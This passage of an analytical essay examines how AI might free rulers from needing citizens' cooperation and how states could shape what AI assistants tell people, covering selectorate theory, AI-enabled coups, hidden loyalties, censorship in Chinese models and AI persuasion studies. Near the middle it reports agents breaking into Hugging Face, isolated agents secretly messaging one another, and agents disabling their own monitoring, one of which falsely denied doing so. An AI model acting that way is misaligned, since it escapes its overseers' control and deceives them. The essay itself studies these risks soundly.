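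The authorities can visit many protesters after a protest is over. After China's blank-paper protests, they traced even some people who had covered their faces and had no contact with the police, and warned them at home never to protest again. Crowds used to offer some anonymity. People who now expect such a visit may stay away from the next protest, even if the last one got them what they wanted.

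Iran's cameras were designed to catch women one at a time and were of little use against millions of people. The government survived by using live ammunition and foreign militias, so it still depended on people who were willing to shoot. Anastasopoulos and Lian say the death toll may have exceeded 30,000.

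## Whether rulers would still need people's cooperation

Iran's rulers, like others, depend on people who are willing to shoot. All rulers need soldiers and police to enforce orders, officials to carry them out, workers to keep the economy going and taxpayers to fund the government, and any of these people can refuse. In August 1991, commanders of elite Soviet units refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the hardliners' coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within days.

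Most refusals to cooperate are undramatic. A police officer may ignore an offence, or a clerk may lose a file on purpose. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) points out that governments rely on most people to pay taxes and keep order without constant coercion. Soldiers and police also have families, so a government that harms too many people in the groups it recruits from risks a mutiny.

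Rulers' need for cooperation has influenced what they give their people. States that wanted educated workers and motivated conscripts had a reason to build schools and extend political rights. But rulers can abandon a group that is no longer useful. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) recounts that in nineteenth-century Japan, the samurai were no match for conscripted peasants with modern rifles and soon lost their place in society. Rifles made Japan's rulers depend on many ordinary men instead of a few expert fighters. Machines that fight and do paperwork could free rulers from depending on either group, which would make rulers harder to remove, even where nobody can vote.

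### The price of support

Selectorate theory uses this dependence to predict how rulers spend money. *Political Competition and Economic Growth* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2001) distinguishes the selectorate (everyone with some chance of helping to choose the ruler) from the winning coalition (the people whose support the ruler needs to stay in office). When Richard I of England died in 1199, the selectorate consisted of 197 barons and the pope. In Saddam Hussein's Iraq, every adult could vote, but the winning coalition was the Republican Guard and Saddam's clan.

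A ruler with revenue of 100 can give 10 each to a winning coalition of 10, but only 0.2 each to a coalition of 500. The ruler can also buy public goods, which benefit everyone. Suppose a clean water supply costs 50 and is worth 1 to each of 1,000 citizens. Ten supporters would rather split the 50 and get 5 each. Five hundred supporters would get only 0.1 each, so they prefer the water. In the simple model in *Institutions, Incentives, and Power* (2023), a set of University of Chicago lecture slides, the ruler supplies the good whenever its price is lower than the number of people in the coalition.

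The ruler doesn't have to spend the whole 100. A rival could promise the water and share the remaining 50 among a new coalition, but a supporter who defects may not get a place in it. If all 1,000 citizens belong to the selectorate and each has the same chance of a place, the rival's offer is worth 1.05 to each on average. The ruler only has to give each supporter slightly more than that.

| Winning coalition | What the ruler supplies | Ruler must spend | Ruler keeps | Value to a citizen outside the coalition |
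|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | Water and small payments | 75 | 25 | 1 |
| 100 | Water and small payments | 55 | 45 | 1 |
| 51 | Water and small payments | 52.6 | 47.4 | 1 |
| 49 | Payments only | 51.5 | 48.5 | 0 |
| 10 | Payments only | 10.5 | 89.5 | 0 |

An autocrat's supporters stay loyal even when they get very little of the available money, because the autocrat can easily replace them. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues conclude that under many political systems "good policy is bad politics".

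### When machines take supporters' places

Suppose automation gradually shrinks the coalition the ruler needs from 500 people to 51. Citizens outside it notice no change, because the water keeps running. When the coalition shrinks from 51 to 49, the ruler saves only about 1, but 951 people lose their water. Gradual automation could thus cause a sudden loss, and good public services would not prove that people still had much influence. The loss is sudden because the example has a single good that the ruler either buys or doesn't. With many goods at different prices, people would lose them one by one.

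AI could also make public goods cheaper. If the price of the water fell to 5, even a ruler with ten supporters would supply it. People lose a service only if the coalition shrinks faster than the price falls, and AI may well make medical advice or teaching very cheap. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also count individual liberties and the rule of law as public goods, but granting these mainly makes a ruler less safe, and AI does not obviously make it safer to tolerate an opposition. People could therefore end up healthy and well taught but still unable to criticise anyone in power.

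Automation would also weaken the supporters who remain by making them easier to replace. Soviet leaders could replace any disloyal official with someone from almost the whole population. Similarly, if software could do a general's work, a rival would need the general no more than the ruler does.

However, a ruler needs the coalition's help to install the machines that will replace it. Generals who see this coming have a reason to back a rival while they still command troops, and a ruler who misjudged them would not get a second attempt. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at the think tank Forethought, acknowledged a broader objection in an interview with Qureshi, which is that almost everyone, including much of today's elite, stands to lose if a tiny group takes control. Hadshar answered that change may come too fast for people to coordinate, that they may not notice it, and that returns from AI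 could make many elites rich enough not to resist. A ruler could also automate one service at a time, so that those not yet affected never have a good moment to object.

In a democracy, the size of the winning coalition depends on the voting rules, which automating the army does not change. Goldstein and Salib therefore see no obvious reason why democratic leaders would stop supplying public goods in a future with advanced AI. Their argument holds as long as leaders who lose elections have to leave office. But a leader with an automated army could ignore a defeat, and would then need the support of only the few people who control the machines.

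### Evidence on coalition size

The evidence for selectorate theory is disputed. In the original tests, which used data from many countries, larger coalitions appeared to bring longer lives, more literacy and more freedom. *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival* (Clarke and Stone, 2008) identified a serious flaw in the method. Coalition size and democracy are closely correlated, at about 0.8, so it is hard to tell which explains a good result. The original tests replaced each country's democracy score with the part that the selectorate measures could not predict, which gave coalition size the credit for everything it shared with democracy.

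When Clarke and Stone used the actual scores, 33 of the 70 results lost statistical significance or changed sign. The estimated effect on life expectancy had been more than four times too large. Morrow, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2008) accepted the criticism of the method but maintained that coalition size still predicts public goods and private benefits.

Smaller studies offer some support. In a laboratory experiment in *Coalition Formation and Selectorate Theory* (Bausch, 2017), leaders distributed winnings within a group and then stood for re-selection. Leaders who needed many supporters relied heavily on public goods, while those who needed few were more likely to reward particular people. *Tanzania's Economic and Political Performance* (Smith and Bueno de Mesquita) found that districts with smaller coalitions got more private goods, such as maize vouchers and road construction.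 Counting roads as private goods could affect the result, and is surprising because Goldstein and Salib give infrastructure as an example of a public good. *Political Life Cycles* (Melnick, Smith and Bueno de Mesquita, 2023) found that public goods and freedoms decline the longer a leader stays in power, although coalition size matters more.

The theory is also hard to apply to dictatorships. Gallagher and Hanson, in *Power Tool or Dull Blade?* (2015), question whether its main concepts are useful where no formal institutions govern how power changes hands. Nobody outside the Chinese leadership can say exactly whose support Xi Jinping needs. So the theory gives a plausible reason why rulers who need fewer people would treat the rest worse, but not a reliable estimate of how much worse.

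### The vote as a promise

Selectorate theory explains what rulers do with a given coalition. The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson asked why elites would enlarge their coalition by giving other people the vote. In their 2006 model, as Goldstein and Salib summarise it, a rich elite sets taxes and transfers, and the poor can accept these or revolt. The chance that a revolt would succeed changes over time. When it is high, the elite is willing to promise generous transfers, but the poor know that it will break the promise once the danger has passed.

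A hypothetical example illustrates why the vote solves this problem. Suppose the elite receives 100 a year, and the poor are organised well enough to revolt in one year out of ten. A revolution would destroy much of the economy but leave the poor with 40 a year. If the elite handed over all 100, but only in the years when the poor could revolt, the poor would average 10 a year, so they would revolt. If the poor instead get the vote and use it to tax the elite by 45 every year, they are better off than after a revolution, and the elite keeps 55 a year instead of losing everything.

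Once the poor have the vote, they can expect transfers even in years when revolution is unlikely, because abolishing the vote requires either broad consent or a coup. This model fits Carvalho's account of the Industrial Revolution, in which advanced economies built welfare states to stave off socialist revolutions.

If AI made revolt impossible, an elite that had never granted the vote would have no reason to do so. An elite in a democracy would gain 45 a year by abolishing elections and would no longer fear an uprising, but it would still have to carry out a coup, and soldiers who stood to lose their own votes might refuse to help. Existing democracies would therefore be in most danger if AI also removed the need for willing soldiers.

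The model leaves out people who support others' right to vote on principle, so it probably exaggerates how willing elites would be to abolish elections. But it does suggest that the timing of agreements to share power matters, because an elite that no longer fears anybody has little to gain from signing one. MacAskill and Moorhouse similarly argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that such agreements are feasible only if people work on them before AI begins to improve explosively.

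### Robot soldiers and obedient officials

The political theorist Hannah Arendt anticipated part of this argument in *On Violence* (1970). She argued that power comes from people acting together, while violence depends on tools. Even a tyrant needs helpers, so a government that relies on violence alone loses once its helpers desert. The one exception she allowed was robot soldiers, which could "eliminate the human factor completely" and perhaps let one man with a push button destroy anyone he pleased. Berkowitz connects this remark with Soros's warnings about AI.

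Arendt's exception is limited, because being able to destroy people is not enough to govern them. A ruler with robot soldiers but a human civilian workforce would no longer have to worry about troops refusing to fire, but a general strike could still stop tax collection and shut down ports and hospitals. To stop depending on people's cooperation altogether, the ruler would also have to automate much of the administration and the economy.

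Launching a coup has always required many people's cooperation. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, warns that leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to them personally, that developers could build hidden loyalties into systems that others go on to use, or that a small group could keep the most capable AI to itself. An elected head of government could take power in these ways, as could a general. In the interview with Qureshi, Hadshar said that running a company as large as Amazon or invading a country also takes many willing people, which limits how extreme a project can be.

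The argument is more about whom the machines obey than how many there are. A drone that accepts only lawful orders, and that officers from several institutions can check, might make a coup harder. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend rules against AI that helps with coups, and audits to detect hidden loyalties. Hadshar would also give legislatures, courts and journalists access to the best systems, so that the executive is not the only branch with an AI workforce. These safeguards depend on whether people outside the executive can inspect the systems it uses, which is difficult when those systems are military secrets.

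In late 2026, no government was close to doing without soldiers and officials. The Pentagon is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to unite its drone programmes and aims to have it operating by October 2027, according to DefenseScoop's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026). The plan shows how seriously the largest military power takes such weapons, but people will still run the command. Using foreigners is an older way to get round soldiers' reluctance to shoot their neighbours, and Iran did this in January.

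Automation has gone further in administration than in the military, above all in the United Arab Emirates, although policing in China still needed a lot of human labour in 2025. If these trends continue, rulers will be able to do without clerks who refuse orders sooner than they can do without soldiers who do. Clerks resist less dramatically than soldiers, but a government that wants to strip a minority of its pensions or papers depends more on clerks.

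### Living off AI as other states live off oil

A state that relied on AI for its income might also stop needing its citizens' work and taxes. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine call this the intelligence curse, after the resource curse that afflicts many countries with oil or minerals. In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), they argue that states build schools, roads and honest courts largely because productive citizens pay more tax. A government that lives off oil has less reason to provide them. If AI did most of the work, governments could live off taxes on a few AI companies and would have less reason to provide them too.

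Drago and Laine add that AI could be worse than oil. Oil runs out, which gives Saudi Arabia a reason to develop other industries, and workers have to pump it. They suggest tracking where governments get their money. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of the average OECD country's revenue in 2022, while oil supplies about 30% of Norway's revenue and 75% of Saudi Arabia's. This measure is useful but incomplete, because corporate taxes can rise while the companies that pay them still employ millions of people.

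Some of the evidence for the oil comparison is weak. Drago and Laine cite the Democratic Republic of Congo, where nearly three quarters of people live on less than $2.15 a day despite minerals worth an estimated $24 trillion. But most of that wealth is still in the ground, so it cannot free the government from needing taxpayers, and the country has suffered years of war. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI, is even less accurate when it claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty.

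Oman is one of the better counterexamples. Drago and Laine quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compared it with Equatorial Guinea. Both countries were desperately poor around 1970, and each was ruled by a single autocrat for decades afterwards. Both earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109, and most people stayed in abject poverty while the president's circle took the money.

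Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to threats, arguing that rulers spend money on the population when they fear a revolt and keep it when they feel safe. This is close to Acemoglu and Robinson's logic, except that Oman's people got services but not the power to remove the sultan. Oil money removes one reason for a government to look after its people, so their treatment depends on whether another reason remains, such as fear of a revolt.

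Drago and Laine accept this but expect AI to remove the threat as well, through surveillance and autonomous drones. They also note that a ruler who gives in to a threat can later break the deal. If they are right about the drones, Oman's example is not very reassuring, but their argument then depends on military automation at least as much as on where the revenue comes from.

Norway is the best-known exception. It has put its oil income into a fund worth more than $300,000 per citizen, and it remains one of the world's most democratic countries. It was already a stable democracy with an efficient, fairly honest bureaucracy when it found oil. Drago and Laine also cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those that were already relatively democratic escaped this harm. On this evidence, income from AI would be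 more likely to keep closed societies closed than to undermine established democracies. But there is no example yet of a democracy surviving when it needs hardly any of its citizens' labour. Even Norway gets about 70% of its state revenue from sources other than oil, and its government still needs nurses, teachers and soldiers.

Goldstein and Salib reject the comparison with oil states for another reason. The economist Hazem Beblawi, whose work on oil states Kulveit and colleagues cite, wrote that a rentier state's income has to come from abroad and that only a few people can be involved in earning it. Income from inside the country does not count, even if it is substantial. If citizens own the AI systems, the government must persuade them to pay, and they could threaten to shut down production. Even if one company owned all the AI, Goldstein and Salib argue, voters could elect a government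 that taxed it heavily or took it over.

The strength of this reply depends on how many people own the AI. Millions of owners would have much the same leverage as millions of workers. A thousand owners would be more like a winning coalition, which a ruler could satisfy with private favours. Voters could break up that arrangement as long as elections decided who governed, and Goldstein and Salib expect redistribution to spread ownership. But if the government owned the dominant system, the country would be much like an oil state, even though the income came from within its borders.

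### Losing influence without a coup

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose influence over the state gradually, without anyone seizing power. In their account, people deliberately keep a state roughly in line with their wishes by voting and protesting, but the state also has to take some account of them because it needs their work. The effect of that need is easy to overlook because no state has ever managed without its people.

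Kulveit and colleagues expect governments to adopt AI to keep up with rival states, save money and avoid corrupt or disobedient officials. Each decision may be sensible, and people may enjoy lower crime and better services. But a growing share of tax would come from AI profits, and ministers would increasingly ask AI which laws to pass and how to write them. The laws would become too complicated for people to follow unaided. Elections would continue, but changing the government would have little effect. Such a society could formally pass Popper's test, since voters could still dismiss ministers peacefully, even though the ministers had lost control of what the state does. The central authority would be weaker too, so this is not quite the concentration of power that worries Soros.

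There is some historical evidence that a state's need for people helps to open a society. Kulveit and colleagues say that the autocratic governments of South Korea and Taiwan had to invest in education, and that this helped turn both countries into democracies about two generations later. But China has also needed educated workers for decades, and its government remains closed to challenge. A state's need for people's work may be necessary for openness but not enough to produce it.

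Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the account leaves out conflict. Its feedback loops all make matters worse, and society slides towards disaster without serious opposition, whereas in reality people interpret what is happening to them, form movements and demand new policies. Kulveit and colleagues do discuss resistance, but they expect economic, cultural and political pressures to reinforce one another and overwhelm it. Jedlička is more persuasive in arguing that the expectation of advanced AI could cause upheaval before the technology arrives. Workers who expect to lose their jobs in five years can strike now, while employers and governments still need them. They may not do so in time, however, because people often underestimate the danger to themselves. In a 2023 survey that Carvalho cites, 62% of respondents expected AI to have a major impact on workers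 in general over twenty years, but only 28% expected a major impact on themselves.

### Disobedient machines and cheap weapons

Automation makes rulers depend on new people, who can also refuse to cooperate. A ruler who replaced 100,000 soldiers with drones would depend on the engineers who maintain the drones, and perhaps on foreign companies that supply the chips. These people could have more leverage than any soldier had. But a ruler could buy the loyalty of a few hundred engineers with private rewards, because there are so few of them. The engineers would protect the public only if they chose to use their leverage for its benefit. A foreign supplier could demand better treatment of citizens, but the restraint on the ruler would then come from a company or another government, not from the citizens.

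*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run, partly because AI agents may not obey them. These states control people by threatening to punish them, but an AI agent has no family or career to threaten. Autonomous agents could break the law or undermine the regime, which would also face rising unemployment.

A ruler who learned that an automated army could secretly coordinate and disable its own monitoring would have good reason to keep human officers, and incidents disclosed in 2026 make this worry more concrete. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a security test. METR, an independent evaluator, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had been exchanging messages, and that about 700 of them took part in the break-in. In October, OpenAI described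 two cases in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the monitoring of their own work, and one agent falsely denied doing so, according to ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

Still, this kind of disobedience is a poor substitute for a soldier's conscience. The agents in the Hugging Face case seem to have been looking for information on how the test was scored, and nothing suggests that they objected to harming anyone. An unreliable machine may attack the wrong people or ignore an order to stop. If engineers make these machines reliable, rulers will get more obedient machines, unless the engineers also train them to refuse unlawful orders.

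Goldstein and Salib suggest that AI agents with goals of their own might bargain with rulers, much as the poor do in Acemoglu and Robinson's model. Agents with little wealth might demand a share of tax revenue. But in that model the elite makes concessions to whoever can threaten it. If the threat came from AI agents, the agents would get that revenue, and human citizens would benefit only if they and the agents acted together.

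Their other suggestion is that technology may make powerful weapons cheap enough for ordinary citizens to get. Rulers would then have more to fear from the public, and so more reason to make credible promises. This is possible, but a threat gives rulers a reason to grant the vote only if doing so ends the threat. A mass movement can call off a revolt once it has won an election law, but nobody can promise that every person with a dangerous drone or a home-made virus will hold back. A ruler who fears individuals has more reason to watch everyone than to let them vote.

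## Control over what people read and believe

Even citizens who keep their votes and bargaining power must learn that a policy has failed before they can use either against it. Some failures, such as unpaid wages, are obvious, but others become visible only when somebody compares cases. A parent whose child falls ill cannot tell whether a new water treatment is to blame unless somebody compares towns that have the treatment with towns that don't, and publishes the result. If nobody does, or if a hundred invented comparisons appear next to the real one, voters may well re-elect the government responsible. Elections would continue, but the society would have lost the criticism that Popper relied on to find mistakes.

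A government can control what people read and believe by removing material, burying it under other material, shaping what AI assistants tell people, or using AI to argue with people individually.

| Route | Who controls it | What a state needs |
|---|---|---|
| Removing material | Platforms, publishers and network operators | Legal power over these companies and control of connections abroad |
| Flooding | Anyone who can produce and post material cheaply | Very little, though a state with its own media can do much more |
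| Shaping assistants | Developers, who choose the training data and the rules | Power over developers, or over much of the text in a language |
| Tailored persuasion | Whoever runs the model and whoever owns the channel to the audience | A capable model, which is cheap, and people's attention, which is not |

### Removing material and burying it

The Chinese state leaves most censorship to companies, which now do much of it with AI and risk fines or closure if they fail to remove banned posts. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu et al., 2026) draws on the political scientist Margaret Roberts, who showed that censorship can work through friction, even when some banned material remains available. If something takes effort to find, most people won't bother, though determined ones will still find it.

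In *The Impact of Media Censorship*, Chen and Yang (2019) gave university students in Beijing free access to an uncensored internet and tracked what they read and believed over 18 months. The sample was 1,800 students, according to Quartz's *Access to the uncensored media changes Chinese views*. Free access alone did not lead students to read politically sensitive news. Students who also received temporary incentives to visit a blocked site kept reading it and others after the incentives ended.

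SCCEI's *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?* reports that students newly exposed to uncensored information were 42% more likely to know about protests in Hong Kong and 64% more likely to consider studying abroad. They also became more pessimistic about China's economy and government, but they passed on little of this to other students. Using a simple model based on these results, Chen and Yang concluded that Chinese censorship could survive even if many citizens gained uncensored access.

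University students are probably more curious about foreign news than most people, so their lack of interest is striking. But the experiment predates ChatGPT, and AI assistants may change the result. Someone who never looks for foreign newspapers may still ask an assistant why the local factory closed. Assistants could therefore inform people who had no interest in the news or, if censored, mislead people who had never encountered the firewall.

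Flooding works in the opposite way, by making true information hard to pick out. In January 2024, robocalls that used AI to imitate President Biden's voice reached an estimated 25,000 voters in New Hampshire and urged them not to vote in the primary. Investigators from several states then had to trace the source. Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues use the case in *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* to show that producing such material costs almost nothing, while checking and correcting it is still slow. Even truthful material can cause this problem if there is too much to check.

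A foreign state can flood a society with disinformation even if it has no legal power there, so flooding threatens open societies more directly than censorship does. Public bodies can respond quickly, as some agencies did during the Covid-19 pandemic by publishing accurate, funny replies within minutes of spotting a hoax. But such replies depend on somebody knowing the truth, and Jackson and Woolley (2025), in *AI's Real Dangers for Democracy*, warn that economic trends in media and technology threaten already weak sources of trustworthy information.

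### What Chinese assistants refuse to answer

China's 2023 rules on generative AI extended its censorship to language models. Developers must uphold "core socialist values", and a service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment before release. By November 2025, 611 AI services and 306 apps had registered with the regulator, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*. The state can control models it doesn't own by keeping unapproved ones off the market.

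Pan and Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese and five American models released between 2023 and early 2025. When they asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The American models refused between 0 and 2.8% of the time. Some answers were false. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize winner whom China imprisoned, as a Japanese scientist known for his contributions to nuclear weapons technology.

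Censorship of the web could explain part of this gap, because a model trained on censored text has less to learn from. If that were the main reason, the Chinese models should have done much better in English. They refused somewhat less often in English, but the difference between languages was much smaller than that between Chinese and American models. The gap between the two groups was also smaller on 30 less sensitive topics. Pan and Xu think government rules are probably an important cause, but stress that an observational study cannot prove it.

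In a more recent experiment, Liu and colleagues wrote requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity and changed only the place names and the word for the government. Four Chinese models refused 86% of the requests set in China, 24% of those set in a foreign democracy and 28.5% of those set in an invented place. Kimi, for example, gave detailed advice on organising a petition in a Canadian city but declined to do so for Chinese cities. American models also refused more often when the setting was China (23%) than when it was a foreign democracy (0%).

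The Chinese models were especially likely to refuse to help people organise. They refused 54% of requests to mobilise people in support of the government, compared with 42% of requests that criticised it without organising anyone. Earlier research found a similar pattern on Chinese social media, where censors left much criticism alone and concentrated on posts that could bring people together. However, the models refused more criticism than that pattern would suggest, which may also reduce what rulers learn from complaints.

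People may not notice this kind of censorship, because only the user sees a refusal, whereas researchers can find and count deleted posts. Instead of refusing outright, the models deflected 23% of political requests in Chinese, for instance by referring the user to official channels, compared with 2% in English. A low overall refusal rate can also hide censorship of particular topics. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) found that DeepSeek refused 2.5 to 2.7% of the study's prompts, fewer than OpenAI's GPT-4.1, but that the refusals clustered on topics sensitive in China.

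Restrictions spread further when developers train them into the model than when they put them in a filter around it. In *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025), an audit of DeepSeek, the company's service sometimes returned the error message "Content Exists Risk" instead of an answer. A message like this probably comes from a filter, which people who run their own copy of the model would avoid. If the model itself has learned to refuse, every copy will refuse unless somebody retrains it, including copies in foreign companies' products.

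### State media in other countries' models

A state can also influence assistants made by companies it has no power over. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) gathered about 530,000 Chinese newspaper articles that followed government scripts and about 199,000 articles from an app that teaches Xi Jinping Thought. They searched for long passages from these articles in a large open collection of Chinese web text of the kind developers use for training. About 3.1 million documents matched, which is only 1.64% of the collection but 41 times the number from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the share that matched ranged from about 3% to 24%.

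Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites. A developer who excluded those sites would still take in most of the state's text, because other people had copied it.

Waight and colleagues tested whether such text changes a model's answers by giving extra training to Llama 2, an open model that had seen little Chinese. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, it answered questions about China more favourably than the original model almost 80% of the time. When the researchers asked in Chinese whether China was an autocracy, the original model answered that it was, but the model trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China was a democracy. Other state-controlled news and ordinary Chinese web text shifted the model's answers in the same direction, but less strongly.

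Commercial models can describe a government more favourably in one language than in another. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same political questions in Chinese and English, without knowing which was which. They judged the Chinese answer more favourable to China's government 75% of the time, but found no such difference for questions about other subjects. In a test of 37 countries with languages spoken mostly within their borders, commercial models tended to describe governments of countries with little press freedom more favourably in the national language than in English.

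The Llama experiment is good evidence that state media can cause this bias, but weaker evidence that it did so in commercial models. Their developers don't publish the training data, and people who write in Chinese may favour the government for other reasons. The scripted articles had a stronger effect than other Chinese text, which makes state media a more plausible cause. Waight and colleagues repeated several of the tests with newer models and got similar results. They think the influence has so far been unintentional, but that governments now have a reason to seek it.

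To influence an AI assistant's answers, a state would need to publish a great deal of consistently phrased text, preferably in a language that few people elsewhere use. State media can also afford to be free, while many independent newspapers charge. Users then get the state's position from an apparently neutral assistant, with no sign of where it came from.

Developers can filter state propaganda out of training data. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a European model whose developers did this with Russian propaganda. They argued that Russian-language text on some topics reflects only the official view because the law suppresses the alternatives. Filtering cannot restore what people were afraid to write. Someone also has to decide what counts as propaganda, which gives the developer, or a regulator whose lists the developer uses, some influence of its own.

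### Machines that argue

A government might want to change people's minds as well as limit what they read. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 language models. They told the models to argue for a particular position on one of 707 issues, and participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after. The models moved opinion by 8.3 points relative to a control group when told simply to be as persuasive as possible, and by 10.6 points when told to supply facts and evidence.

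Tailoring arguments to a person's background added less than one point. This is somewhat reassuring, because it suggests that keeping a detailed file on every citizen would make a state's arguments only slightly more persuasive. The models gained more from being able to reply, as conversations were 41 to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word written message. But Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues cite a study of 900 people in which GPT-4 was highly persuasive when it had personal data, and neither study tested an assistant that a person had used for years. A government could also use its files to choose whom to approach, even if they didn't improve its arguments.

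Persuasion doesn't require an especially large model. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that ten times more computing power would add about 1.6 points to a model's persuasive effect. They got a larger gain by having a small open model write at least 12 possible replies at each turn and a second model choose the one most likely to persuade. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to 9, matching a much larger OpenAI model from August 2024. A poor government or an opposition group could use the same method.

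In the same experiments, methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. When the researchers told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. They estimated that the most persuasive combination of methods would shift opinion by 15.9 points, with about 22 checkable claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate. That is six or seven false claims, compared with about one in the average conversation. The false claims seem to have been a by-product of making so many claims, because telling a model to invent information did not make it more persuasive. An honest government could therefore check its claims without necessarily losing much influence.

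A dishonest speaker would face little penalty. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found almost no relationship between how many of a speaker's claims were false and whether listeners thought the speaker had lied. AI was 4.6 points more persuasive than elite debaters and 5.9 points more persuasive than professional canvassers. Among people who initially opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24 to 34% after talking to a human. AI's advantage over debaters given extra coaching vanished when it had to write as slowly and briefly as they did, so the advantage probably came from the amount of information it provided.

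These results matter most where one side controls the AI doing the persuading. Even if both sides in a campaign have good models, the companies that supply them could favor one side by deciding which positions the models will argue for. A government with power over those companies could make that decision for them.

### Government as a feedback loop

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues describe government as a loop with three stages. In the input stage, people send demands and information to institutions by voting, complaining, protesting or going to court. In the processing stage, legislatures, courts and offices weigh this input and make decisions. In the feedback stage, they publish the decisions and the reasons for them, so that people can object and have mistakes corrected.

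Suppose a city changes how it allocates public housing, and the new rule treats large families unfairly. AI can weaken public input by letting a few landlords send thousands of different, well-written letters supporting the rule. Checking identities would stop landlords from inventing people, but a long, careful letter would still be much weaker evidence than it used to be that the writer cared. Activists caused similar trouble without AI after the 2020 American election, when they flooded election offices with records requests and staff in Maricopa County had to neglect other work.

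The city might use AI to sort the letters, and any bias in the sorting would then determine whose complaints officials read. Mistakes become difficult to correct if an AI system also decides individual cases. The system can give a family a fluent explanation that may not match how it reached its decision, and a court cannot cross-examine the system as it would an official. The family doesn't learn whether the rule was wrong or was misapplied, so its next complaint may address the wrong problem.

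This account explains how a society could lose the ability to correct mistakes without anyone censoring it. It also connects the problem to central power, because an office with too many submissions has a reason to charge fees, add forms or stop listening. The evidence for the whole loop is weaker than the evidence for its parts. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues rely mostly on plausible mechanisms and separate incidents, and do not measure whether governments have become slower to correct mistakes. Britain's rise in benefit appeals might be an early sign of congestion or might show that AI helps people challenge bad decisions.

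Cities can also change how they collect public opinion. Some online platforms ask people to vote on short statements and identify those that opposing groups agree on, which makes a flood of letters useless. Panels of randomly chosen citizens are even harder to flood, because fake people can't volunteer for them.

The account includes two effects on belief that seem to conflict. If millions of people use a few similar models, they may come to describe problems in the same way and overlook alternatives. But an assistant that tends to agree with its users may reinforce what each of them already believes. Both could happen, since people can share a vocabulary and still disagree. However, earlier fears about online "filter bubbles" proved exaggerated, as Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues acknowledge, so the claim that assistants reinforce existing beliefs needs direct evidence from long-term users.

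### Rival assistants and short-lived effects

Competition between AI assistants is a strong protection where it exists. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) tested 19 models on claims critical of China that appear in mainstream Western reporting and human rights documents. DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96% of harmless political requests but only 18% of the requests critical of China. The drop was less than 10 percentage points for ten of the models. A person who distrusts one assistant's answer can put the same question to another in seconds, which is much easier than comparing newspapers was.

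Assistants can also translate a foreign report or explain a budget to someone who couldn't read it unaided. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) examined nearly 249,000 political messages to assistants and found that users sought information or an explanation in 65% of them. Such help benefits critics of a government as long as the answers are reliable, but it also makes control of the assistants more valuable to the government.

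The persuasion experiments probably overstate what a campaign could achieve. In their 2026 study, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after five to ten months and found that AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, while the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, and the researchers paid people to take part. If a government wanted to hold one such conversation with each of 30 million voters, it would need seven million hours of the voters' time. AI could easily handle that many conversations, but voters may not want to take part.

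Changing someone's opinion is also different from getting them to act on it. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) studied this using real petitions and donations, and Hackenburg and colleagues cite it as evidence that conversations full of information are less effective at producing political action. That limits how much active support a ruler could gain through persuasion, but it matters less if the ruler only wants people to stay at home.

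An assistant that people consult every day would already have their attention. It could raise a subject repeatedly, so the effect of each conversation would not need to last. Nobody has measured the effect of years of such use, and it could be much larger or smaller than these experiments suggest.

Warnings may help people resist AI persuasion. In the experiments in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), reading a general warning before a model tried to change their views helped protect participants. In other research, labelling a message as AI-generated has not had this effect, so the content of a warning seems to matter.

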